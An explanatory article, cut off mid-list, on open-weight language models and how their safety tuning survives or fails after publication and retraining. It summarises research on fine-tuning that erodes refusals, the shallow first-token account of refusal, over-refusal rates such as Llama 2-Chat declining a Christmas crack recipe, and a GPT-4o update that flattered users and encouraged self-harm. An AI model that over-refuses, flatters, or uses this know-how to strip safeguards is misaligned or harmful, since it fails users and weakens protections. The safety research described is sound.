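# Open-source language models and safety tuning that no single company controls

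## Publishing a model's weights and what happens to its safeguards

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. With most of the best-known chatbots, a company keeps the weights on its own servers and people use the model over the internet. After the main training run, developers of both kinds do safety tuning, which trains the model to decline harmful requests or handle them carefully. A company that runs its own model can back up this tuning with filters, monitoring and account rules. Publishing the weights removes most of these protections and also lets anyone who downloads the model redo the tuning.

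### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of small calculating units with connections between them. A weight is a number that records the strength of one connection, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. During pre-training, the main training run, the network repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been specifically trained to answer or refuse questions.

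Post-training comes next and needs less computing power. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example prompts with good answers, including refusals, and train the model to reproduce the answers. Developers then train the model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. A large collection of these judgments is called preference data. The developer uses it to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would pick, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. If the people judging the answers prefer a refusal when someone asks for help with a poisoning, the model learns to refuse such requests more often. Some developers have another language model judge the answers (AI feedback). Others skip the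 reward model and train the language model directly on the preference data, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO).

Post-training adjusts the same weights that encode the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, rather than adding a separate component for refusals. Anyone who copies the weights therefore copies the refusals too, and anyone who can continue the training can change them. Retraining a finished model costs far less than building a leading one from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

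### Hosted, open-weight and fully open

A model is different from the system built around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in which OpenAI combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. Users reach a hosted model only through such a system, but people who download an open-weight model get it without the system.

People often call such releases "open source", though most are less open than the term implies. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. The developer of a fully open model publishes the weights, training data, code and recipe. Ai2, an American nonprofit, works this way, and notes that researchers often have only a model's final weights and nothing that would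 explain how it developed. Its latest release, described in *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026), is a set of five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters (here, another word for weights). Ai2 also published the code, the logs and snapshots of the models from throughout training. This matters for safety tuning because an outsider with only the weights can test whether a model refuses and change how it does so, but needs the training data as well to work out which examples taught it to refuse.

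A model can be both hosted and open-weight. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can use it through Amazon's cloud service or download it and run it on their own hardware. Amazon can still filter and monitor use of the model on its cloud service, but not on customers' hardware.

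### Which safeguards survive publication

| Safeguard | On a hosted model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Sits in the weights, which only the company can change | Survives in every copy until someone retrains that copy |
| Input and output filters | Separate software checks each prompt and answer | Survive only where the person running the model installs them |
| Monitoring | The company can scan traffic for signs of abuse | Lost: traffic on other people's machines never reaches the developer |
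| Account bans | The company shuts out a user who breaks the rules | Lost: a downloaded copy needs no account |
| Updates | One change reaches every user | Partly lost: the developer can publish a new version, but old copies stay as they are |
| Withdrawal | The company switches the model off | Mostly lost: the developer can stop new downloads, but existing copies go on working |

Of the safeguards listed, only refusal training is contained in the weights, and so far it is not very firmly fixed there. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute describes it as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights. The institute's testers found that safeguards barely hindered them when they ran recent open-weight models on hacking tasks. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk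 Management* that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough retraining on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make doing so burdensome. They also note that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to switch safeguards off.

Some developers do more safety training before they publish a model's weights. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says it gave the model additional safety training because its weights would be public, and reports strong safeguards across the risk categories it measured. The announcement gives no safety results for copies that other people have retrained, which would matter most here.

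Filters keep some of their value after a model's weights are published. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and although users can trivially disable it, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out, many have no wish to. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an earlier guide from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that such a filter still catches accidental harm, stops unsophisticated misusers, and gives businesses a ready-made component to build into their products.

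A company can monitor users and ban them only while it controls access to its model, and it loses that control when it publishes the weights. It also can no longer see which harmful requests got through and train or filter against them the following week. Instead, it hears about failures from journalists and researchers, if at all. Publication also weakens labels on AI-generated text and images. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a host can label everything its service produces, whereas someone running a private copy can leave the labels off.

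Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models to show why open-weight models are harder to update or withdraw. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that model's weights were public and people were downloading them from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. A developer can open a closed model later, but it cannot close a model once the weights are public.

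A commentary in Tech Policy Press (2026) objects that a government ban on a dangerous open-weight model could still be effective, because most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. That seems correct for ordinary users and companies. The argument is weaker for people who already have a copy or work from abroad, and the commentary itself identifies offshore facilities as the real enforcement problem. The UK institute takes a middle position, that halting downloads slows the spread of a model but doesn't reverse it.

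### One model from developer to end user

Suppose a company trains Heron, a model with 30 billion parameters. A model this size can run on a home computer. Meta's Muse Glimmer, which is equally large, runs on a Mac or PC with a single consumer graphics card (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*).

Before releasing Heron 1.0, its developer controls the training data, the safety tuning, the licence and the filter it plans to publish with the model. After uploading the model to the Hub, Hugging Face's public platform for models, datasets and applications, the developer can only publish a Heron 1.1 and ask people to switch.

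The platform can add a warning to Heron's page, require people to log in before downloading, or take the page down, but it can't control copies people have already downloaded.

A hobbyist who wants a good cooking assistant downloads Heron 1.0 and retrains it on thousands of recipes and kitchen questions. She leaves out the filter because it slows her computer. She does not try to remove the model's refusals, but some may disappear anyway. Tse and colleagues warn that retraining on harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a model's safety training. She uploads the result as Heron-Cook, a derivative model, and builds a small website where people can chat with it.

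What end users can change depends on how they access the model. On the website, they can change only what they type. As the host, the hobbyist could filter prompts, keep logs and block people just as a large company does, if she has the time and inclination. A user who downloads Heron-Cook can do everything she could do with the model, including retrain it again.

The developer then discovers that Heron 1.0 gives dangerous advice about medicines and fixes the flaw in 1.1. Heron-Cook is built on 1.0, so it keeps the flaw unless the hobbyist hears of the fix and repeats her work on 1.1. Her users may not know that Heron was involved. Real chains of modified models can be longer and cross several countries, which is why Casper and colleagues expect it to be hard to determine who is responsible for a harm.

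A model's size somewhat limits who can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Meta suggests two top-end Mac Studios for running it on a desktop. Retraining a model that large takes even more hardware, so Tse and colleagues attribute the misuse risk from the largest models mainly to well-resourced groups. But once one such group retrains the model and uploads the result, everyone else needs only enough hardware to run it.

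### Who publishes weights, and what other people gain

By late 2026, several kinds of organization publish open-weight models. In its launch figures for Ergo, Amazon (2026) compares it with open-weight models that include Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot and GLM 5.3 from Z.ai, both Chinese companies, Large 4 from the French company Mistral, and Meta's Muse Spark Open. Ai2 publishes as a nonprofit. Hugging Face hosts nearly all of these models, and its own staff train and publish others. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, counted 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open in some fashion. Few companies keep the same policy for long. RedMonk noted that OpenAI went from open (GPT-2) to closed (GPT-3) and back to open (gpt-oss). Meta has since done the same, moving from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark and then, in October, to Muse Spark Open.

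In Mozilla's 2026 developer survey, 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. However, projects built on open models reached production less often than those built on closed ones.

One reason to use an open-weight model is privacy. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines sends nothing to the developer. "Your data's never leaving your servers", the researcher Nagle says in an article from MIT Sloan, though he concedes that switching to an open model costs money at first. Another reason is permanence. The UK AI Security Institute counts it as a benefit that a provider cannot alter or retire an open-weight model that others depend on. For the same reason, a developer cannot recall a bad model, as the bottom of the table shows.

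Some research on how models work internally requires the weights, so researchers cannot do it on a hosted model. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Open weights also reach people whom no company was going to serve. Mozilla's examples are a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal.

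The most ambitious claim is that openness makes AI safer overall. An open letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) argues that intruders can breach closed models too, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders never detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Defenders against cyberattacks also need capable models they can inspect and adapt. Some proponents have a stake in this case. Microsoft's cloud offers open-weight models, and Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues with the safety organisation Concordia AI, publishes them. The UK institute, which sells no such product, lists many of the same benefits.

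Open-weight models have also already contributed to harm. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For text models, the evidence is more about what could happen, and much depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Retraining a model to remove its refusals adds little risk if people can get nearly all the same information from an older model or a search engine. It adds far more if the model can find and exploit software flaws better than any other tool available to an attacker, and the developer cannot undo the release.

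## Llama 2-Chat: a company's safety tuning after others retrain it

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of open-weight models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each size came as a base model and as Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had tuned for conversation and safety. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail the considerable work Meta put into this tuning, so that other developers could build on it. By October, researchers from three universities and IBM had retrained the smallest chat model on ordinary, harmless data and found that it refused less often, which showed that developers could easily weaken the model's refusals by accident.

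### How Meta trained the refusals

Meta began with supervised fine-tuning on 27,540 example answers. For the safety examples, annotators wrote a prompt that might draw an unsafe answer, then wrote the safe answer the model should give. Meta stopped collecting these after a few thousand, because the model was soon writing more detailed safe answers than the average annotator. From then on, annotators compared answers instead of writing them.

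The annotators wrote the prompts themselves and also marked how much better the preferred answer was. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons. It used separate tasks and guidelines for helpfulness and safety because bomb-making instructions, for example, can be both helpful and unsafe. In the safety task, annotators tried to provoke unsafe answers and often succeeded. In 35% of the pairs both answers were unsafe, so the annotator could only choose the less bad one.

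Meta then trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each started as a copy of the chat model, with the part that predicts the next word replaced by a part that outputs a single score. Training made this quantity as small as possible:

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

The two $r$ terms are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $m$ is a margin that is larger when the annotator had a strong preference. The quantity is small only when the chosen answer outscores the rejected one by clearly more than the margin.

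Meta used two reward models because helpfulness and safety can conflict. An explanation of how a Ponzi scheme works scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. Neither model was very reliable when two answers were close in quality. The safety model agreed with annotators on 64.5% of all pairs in Meta's safety test, and on 94.3% of those where the annotator had rated one answer "significantly better".

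Meta used only one of the two scores for each answer. It used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer or if the answer's safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score, so being very helpful couldn't make up for a very low safety score. The threshold was fairly lenient, missing 45% of unsafe answers, though 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. During reinforcement learning, Meta also subtracted a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, which made the chat model less likely to learn odd answers that score well but that people dislike.

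Meta went through five versions this way. It gathered new comparisons every week, because a reward model becomes less accurate as the chat model's answers drift from those the reward model was trained on. More than 350 people also tried to provoke harmful answers, an exercise known as red teaming, and Meta trained its models on what they found. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of successful prompts per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

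In the final safety test, human raters judged answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts. Llama 2-Chat broke the safety guidelines about as often as rival models, or less often. Touvron and colleagues warn that the raters applied Meta's own content standards, which probably favoured Meta's models. Comparing the model before and after tuning is more informative. On ToxiGen, a test for hateful language about social groups, the 70-billion-parameter model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time before tuning and 0.01% afterwards.

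### The price in false refusals

To measure the side effects of safety data, Meta trained six versions of the model on the same helpfulness data and between none and all of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. Average helpfulness scores hardly changed, but the models with more safety data refused more legitimate requests (over-refusal). Even the model trained on all the safety data wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. On 210 harmless prompts that Meta wrote to sound dangerous, the rate ranged from 15% to 27% across the models. In one case, Llama 2-Chat refused to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, because crack is an illegal drug.

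Few users would see a refusal rate near 27%, because few people mostly ask harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as questions about bomb drinks or Christmas crack. The rate could matter much more to a nurse or a security researcher, whose ordinary questions contain such words.

Open-weight chat models still show this trade-off. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 such models, found that some produce little unsafe text but refuse many harmless requests, while others stay useful but comply more often with harmful ones. These tendencies vary little across generations and sizes within a model family, which suggests that they depend more on the developer's tuning method than on model size.

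### Retraining on harmless data

Meta's guide for Llama 2 encouraged developers to retrain the models for their own products. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how such retraining affects the models' refusals, both when developers have no bad intentions and when someone deliberately tries to remove the refusals. For the first case, they used the official recipe to retrain the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on three datasets, going through each once. Alpaca and Dolly are widely used collections of everyday instructions with good answers, and LLaVA-Instruct is used to train models to talk about images.

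The researchers gave the model 330 harmful instructions before and after retraining, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage rules prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

| Training data | Llama 2-Chat 7B, before | Llama 2-Chat 7B, after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
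| Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% | Not tested | Not tested |

The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset comes with its own standing instruction to the model. Retraining Llama 2-Chat on Alpaca raised the number of fully harmful answers from 1 to 53 out of 330. Most answers still did not reach the top score, so a developer who tried a handful of harmful prompts could easily conclude that the safety tuning was intact. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories, perhaps because the original safety data covered them less well.

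Accidental loss of safety tuning isn't limited to open-weight models. It can also happen to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI lets customers retrain through its own service. But OpenAI could add safety examples to a customer's data or test the retrained model before making it available, and Meta can't do either for a downloaded copy of Llama 2-Chat.

### Why the first few words matter

It's not obvious why lessons in following everyday instructions should affect what a model does when asked for malware. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that training for helpfulness might pull against it. A year later, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed a more specific cause: safety tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. (A token is a word or a piece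 of one.)

Llama 2-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Researchers took the Llama 2 base model, which has had no safety tuning, and made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, and a base model learns this pattern from ordinary writing. Safety tuning can therefore get most of its effect by changing only how an answer begins.

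Neither stage of tuning does much to teach the model anything beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. During reinforcement learning, once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never gets far enough into a harmful answer to receive a low score for continuing.

Retraining on harmless data could damage these openings as a side effect. Llama 2-Chat had also learned to open helpful answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas many datasets go straight to the answer. Training on those datasets requires large changes to how the model begins its answers, and these changes may also disturb the refusals. The early rise in harmfulness fits this explanation. After 10 training steps on a set of dialogue summaries, the harmfulness rate had risen from 1.5% to 22.1%, close to the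 25.5% it reached after more than 600 steps.

To test the idea, the researchers retrained the model with a constraint that kept its first five tokens close to the original model's and constrained later tokens much less. After retraining on the summaries, the harmfulness rate was 3.2%, compared with 23.4% after standard retraining, and the model learned the task almost as well. With a dataset of database queries, the rate was 3.2% instead of 15.4%.

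A control experiment weakens this support. When the researchers applied the same weak constraint to every token, with no extra protection for the first five, the rates were 3.9% and 3.3%. So for harmless data, any gentle retraining seems to work nearly as well as adding that protection. The extra protection made a large difference only when the new data were deliberately harmful. Google's Gemma 7B also barely changed under standard retraining on the same harmless datasets, going from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9%, so not every model has the weakness to the same degree.

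### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent test suggests that many of Llama 2-Chat's successors keep their refusals no better than it did after retraining. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used five harmless datasets to make 138 retrained versions of eight chat models. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of those versions.

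Most of the versions came from LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before retraining, and with 34% to 59% after a short LoRA run on everyday instructions or coding tasks. When all its weights were retrained, it complied with 54% to 84%. These rates are much higher than Llama 2-Chat's in 2023, which doesn't show that newer models are more fragile, because the 2023 test counted only answers with the worst possible score, while Cao and colleagues counted every answer that complied.

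The effect depended heavily on the kind of data. Among the LoRA versions of seven of the models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 cases and Dolly in 18 of 21. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect on refusals, but the maths problems raised compliance in Ai2's OLMo 2 13B by 23 to 35 points. Repeating the same training with a different random starting point also changed compliance, typically by 5 points and once by 26. Someone who retrains a model therefore can't rely on a published result for the same model and dataset, and has to test their own copy.

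The same experiments also bear on the cause. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the 138 retrained versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe worked almost perfectly in all of them, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last position before the answer begins, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in versions that still refused.

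This counts against the idea that the models lose the distinction between what is harmful and what isn't. They still have it, but they seem to fail to turn it into a refusal when they produce their first word. The evidence fits the 2024 account fairly well but isn't conclusive, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that models' internal signs of recognising harm persist, and even get clearer, deep into a harmful answer.

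Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained four small models until they did well at a task with checkable answers, such as maths or science questions. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell again. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about where they had started, and only the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, became more harmful on average. Question-and-answer datasets like these did the least damage in Cao and colleagues' experiments, so the two results conflict less than they seem to, and this one offers little reassurance to someone building a general assistant.

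They also found that the verdict can depend on the benchmark and the judge. A model can keep refusing harmful requests and still get worse in other ways. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a retrained GPT-4o mini that still refused most harmful requests. Its few answers to the rest included a death threat about voting, which the original model had not produced.

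Cao et al. and Vishnubhotla et al. both studied retraining. People also make derivative models by merging two models or by compressing one to run on smaller machines. Merging and compression change the weights in other ways, so the figures for retraining may not apply to them.

### What a developer or retrainer can do

The simplest remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the new training data. In 2023 Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Alpaca dataset. Adding 250 safety examples cut the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 500 cut it to 19.7%. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, so using more than 500 didn't help, and the rate stayed far above the 5.5% measured before retraining. They suggest that open-source training software could add such examples by default, which would reach people who have never thought about the problem.

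Too many refusal examples make models turn down harmless requests, such as one for a recipe for the candy called Christmas crack. According to *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026), tuning on refusals can block more than 95% of unsafe prompts on standard tests, but it also has this effect.

Other remedies change the retraining itself. One is the constraint on the first five tokens, though it can slow learning. Llama 2-Chat reached 37.4% on maths problems with the constraint and 41.7% without it. Another is SafeLoRA, which compares a model's weights before and after its original safety tuning to estimate which directions of change matter for safety. It then adjusts a LoRA update where it departs too far from those directions. SafeLoRA needs no extra data or training, but someone still has to choose to use it.

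Before release, the original developer can also try to make the model's refusals more durable. Qi, Panda and colleagues gave Llama 2-Chat further training on 256 artificial examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then switches to a refusal. The model remained nearly as helpful, and it lost less of its safety when they later retrained it on harmless data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly extends the effect of safety training deeper into the answer by changing the order of the examples in DPO. Across three models, this suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, with much of the gain well past the opening words. More durable tuning appeals to open-weight developers because it is included in every copy and requires no extra work from the people who retrain the model.

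### Llama Guard, a filter the deployer has to run

Meta told developers to do their own safety testing and tuning before deploying an application built on Llama 2-Chat, and never presented the model's refusals as sufficient. It also published sample code for checking the model's inputs and outputs. Later in 2023 it released Llama Guard, a separate language model that does this checking.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters that Meta trained to classify text against a standard list of hazards. It labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe and identifies the type of risk.

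A separate filter addresses accidental loss of safety tuning fairly well, because retraining the chat model doesn't change the filter's weights. But Llama Guard 3 is larger than the smallest Llama 2-Chat, so a hobbyist who runs both needs more than twice the memory and waits longer for each answer.

The Llama Guard filter also makes mistakes. After retraining on multiple-choice questions, some of the models in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Such errors would block harmless text in a product, and they can make a broken model look dangerous in research, where Llama Guard is often used to judge answers.

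### Meta's release policy since Llama 2

In 2023 Meta argued that openness would make models safer, because more people could examine and improve them. However, it delayed the release of the Llama 2 model with 34 billion parameters because it lacked time to red-team it. Meta released the other sizes with a licence and an acceptable use policy, which forbid certain uses but can't prevent them.

After Meta moved to the closed Muse Spark, its position on open weights was unclear over the summer of 2026. In August, it released a smaller open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Meta promised more such models soon. Three weeks later, it released Muse Spark 1.3 but would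 not say whether it would publish the weights, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October with conditions, as Chen (2026) notes in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. The licence has what Meta calls "limited commercial terms", which let many but not all developers use the model for free. Meta also says the model met the release thresholds in the company's internal framework for the most severe risks.

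Competition probably influenced the reversal at least as much as any change of mind about safety. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Muse Spark Open and Beam (from the American company Reflection), more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

Meta still wants people to retrain its models. In its announcement of Muse Spark Open, it tells developers that they can easily customise the model and names the software to use. The announcement contains no mention of a filter to run alongside the model and no advice to test its refusals again after retraining.

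## Zephyr: Hugging Face tunes a model on AI feedback

In October 2023, three months after Meta released Llama 2, Hugging Face's alignment team published Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model trained without paying anyone to rate answers. Meta had collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. Hugging Face used AI feedback instead. OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored several models' answers to the same prompts, and the team used DPO to train Zephyr on those scores. On a widely used chat benchmark, Zephyr beat the largest Llama 2-Chat, a model ten times its size. But the team trained it only to be helpful and filtered some cautious answers out of its data. Most of Hugging Face's later models and tools have also left safety tuning to whoever deploys the model.

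### Learning from larger models

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) call their method distillation because a small model learns from text that larger models write. They trained the base model Mistral 7B in two stages.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a public set of 1.47 million dialogues that GPT-3.5 Turbo generated. When the team trained on the whole set, the model capitalized words incorrectly and began answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization and filtered out answers it considered unhelpful, which left about 200,000 dialogues.

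The preference data for the second stage came from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of model answers scored by GPT-4. The researchers took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they collected answers from four models picked at random from a pool of 17, which included GPT-4 itself and three sizes of Llama 2-Chat. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make the scores more consistent, the researchers gave GPT-4 written criteria, showed it all four answers at once and asked it to explain each score.

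Hugging Face used these scores to pair a preferred answer with a rejected one. The preferred answer was the one with the highest average score, and the team picked the rejected answer at random from the other three. Always using the worst answer would have made the comparisons easier and less varied.

The team then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. A typical training run took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 chips. That figure excludes the most expensive work, which other organisations had already done. Mistral had pre-trained the base model, and OpenAI had built the models that wrote the dialogues and scored the answers.

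### Zephyr's scores and GPT-4's judgment

MT-Bench tests a chat model in eight areas, including writing, maths and coding. Each question has a follow-up, and GPT-4 rates the answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr scored 7.34, ahead of Llama 2-Chat 70B at 6.86 but behind GPT-3.5 Turbo at 7.94. It was much weaker than the leading closed models at maths and coding. Llama 2-Chat 70B did slightly better than Zephyr on AlpacaEval, another benchmark judged by GPT-4.

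Tunstall and colleagues also measured what each stage contributed:

| Training given to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on UltraChat | 6.64 |
| The same, then supervised training on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 |
| The same UltraChat training, then one pass of DPO on UltraFeedback's pairs | 7.00 |
| DPO only | 4.76 |

Training on the best answers alone made the model slightly worse, while DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers improved it, so the rejected answers evidently helped. DPO without supervised training failed because the model hadn't learned the format of a conversation. The released Zephyr had three passes of DPO, which accounts for its higher score.

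These results depend heavily on GPT-4, which both scored the training data and graded the benchmark. A model trained on GPT-4's preferences is likely to get a good grade from GPT-4. Tunstall and colleagues name this dependence as their main limitation, since GPT-4 tends to favour models trained on its own output, as well as long answers that may be wrong.

Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs of answers and compared their judgments with GPT-4's. Ties were allowed, so random guessing would produce 33% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with one another about 56% of the time. For ordinary questions, then, GPT-4 was about as good a substitute for a student as another student. The pairs came from general chat datasets, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 and people would agree on when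 a model should refuse.

### How DPO works

To use RLHF, Meta had to train separate reward models, and its chat model had to keep producing new answers for them to score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that skips both steps.

They began with the usual aim of RLHF, which is to find a model that earns a high reward $r$ without moving too far from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy from before preference training. Mathematically, the ideal model has this form:

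$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the ideal model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same answer. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model near the reference, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal model is thus the reference model with high-reward answers made more likely.

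Rearranging the equation gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Calculating $Z(x)$ exactly would require adding up every possible answer, which is impractical. But $Z(x)$ is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The difference between two rewards is all that a loss for preference data needs. Putting it into the kind of loss that Meta used for its reward models, without Meta's extra margin, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

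$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\theta$ stands for its weights.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model. For Zephyr, this was the model after supervised training.
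- $\beta$ was 0.1 for Zephyr.
- $\sigma$ is the same function as in Meta's loss, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

The fraction compares how likely an answer is now with how likely it was before DPO. Its logarithm, $h(y)$, is called the log-ratio. Training changes the weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

Before training, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The preferred answer is now about seven times as likely as before, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as likely. The margin (the quantity inside $\sigma$) is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss has fallen to about 0.47. The next update from this pair will also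 be smaller, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, as Rafailov and colleagues show.

The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, so values of −3 and −8 would give the same loss of 0.47, although both answers would have become less likely. In Zephyr's own training, both kinds of answer became less likely on average. The training log on the model's Hub page, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta / README.md*, lists each log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$. On the pairs set aside for testing, the final averages were −4.5 for preferred answers and −8.3 for rejected ones. Zephyr had learned to rank the preferred answer higher in 78% of those pairs. DPO doesn't specify which other answers should become more likely.

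The final loss on the test pairs was 0.75, worse than the 0.69 of an untrained model, because Zephyr ranked some pairs wrongly with high confidence. The loss on its training pairs was close to zero. This gap is a typical sign of overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely, but the MT-Bench score kept improving.

### Why DPO did not teach Zephyr to refuse

Nothing in the DPO loss measures harm. It contains the probabilities of two answers and a label for the better one, so what the model learns about harmful requests depends on the pairs. Take a prompt that asks for a fraudulent text message:

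- If both answers provide the message, DPO makes the one with the higher score more likely, and the model may learn to write more convincing fraud.
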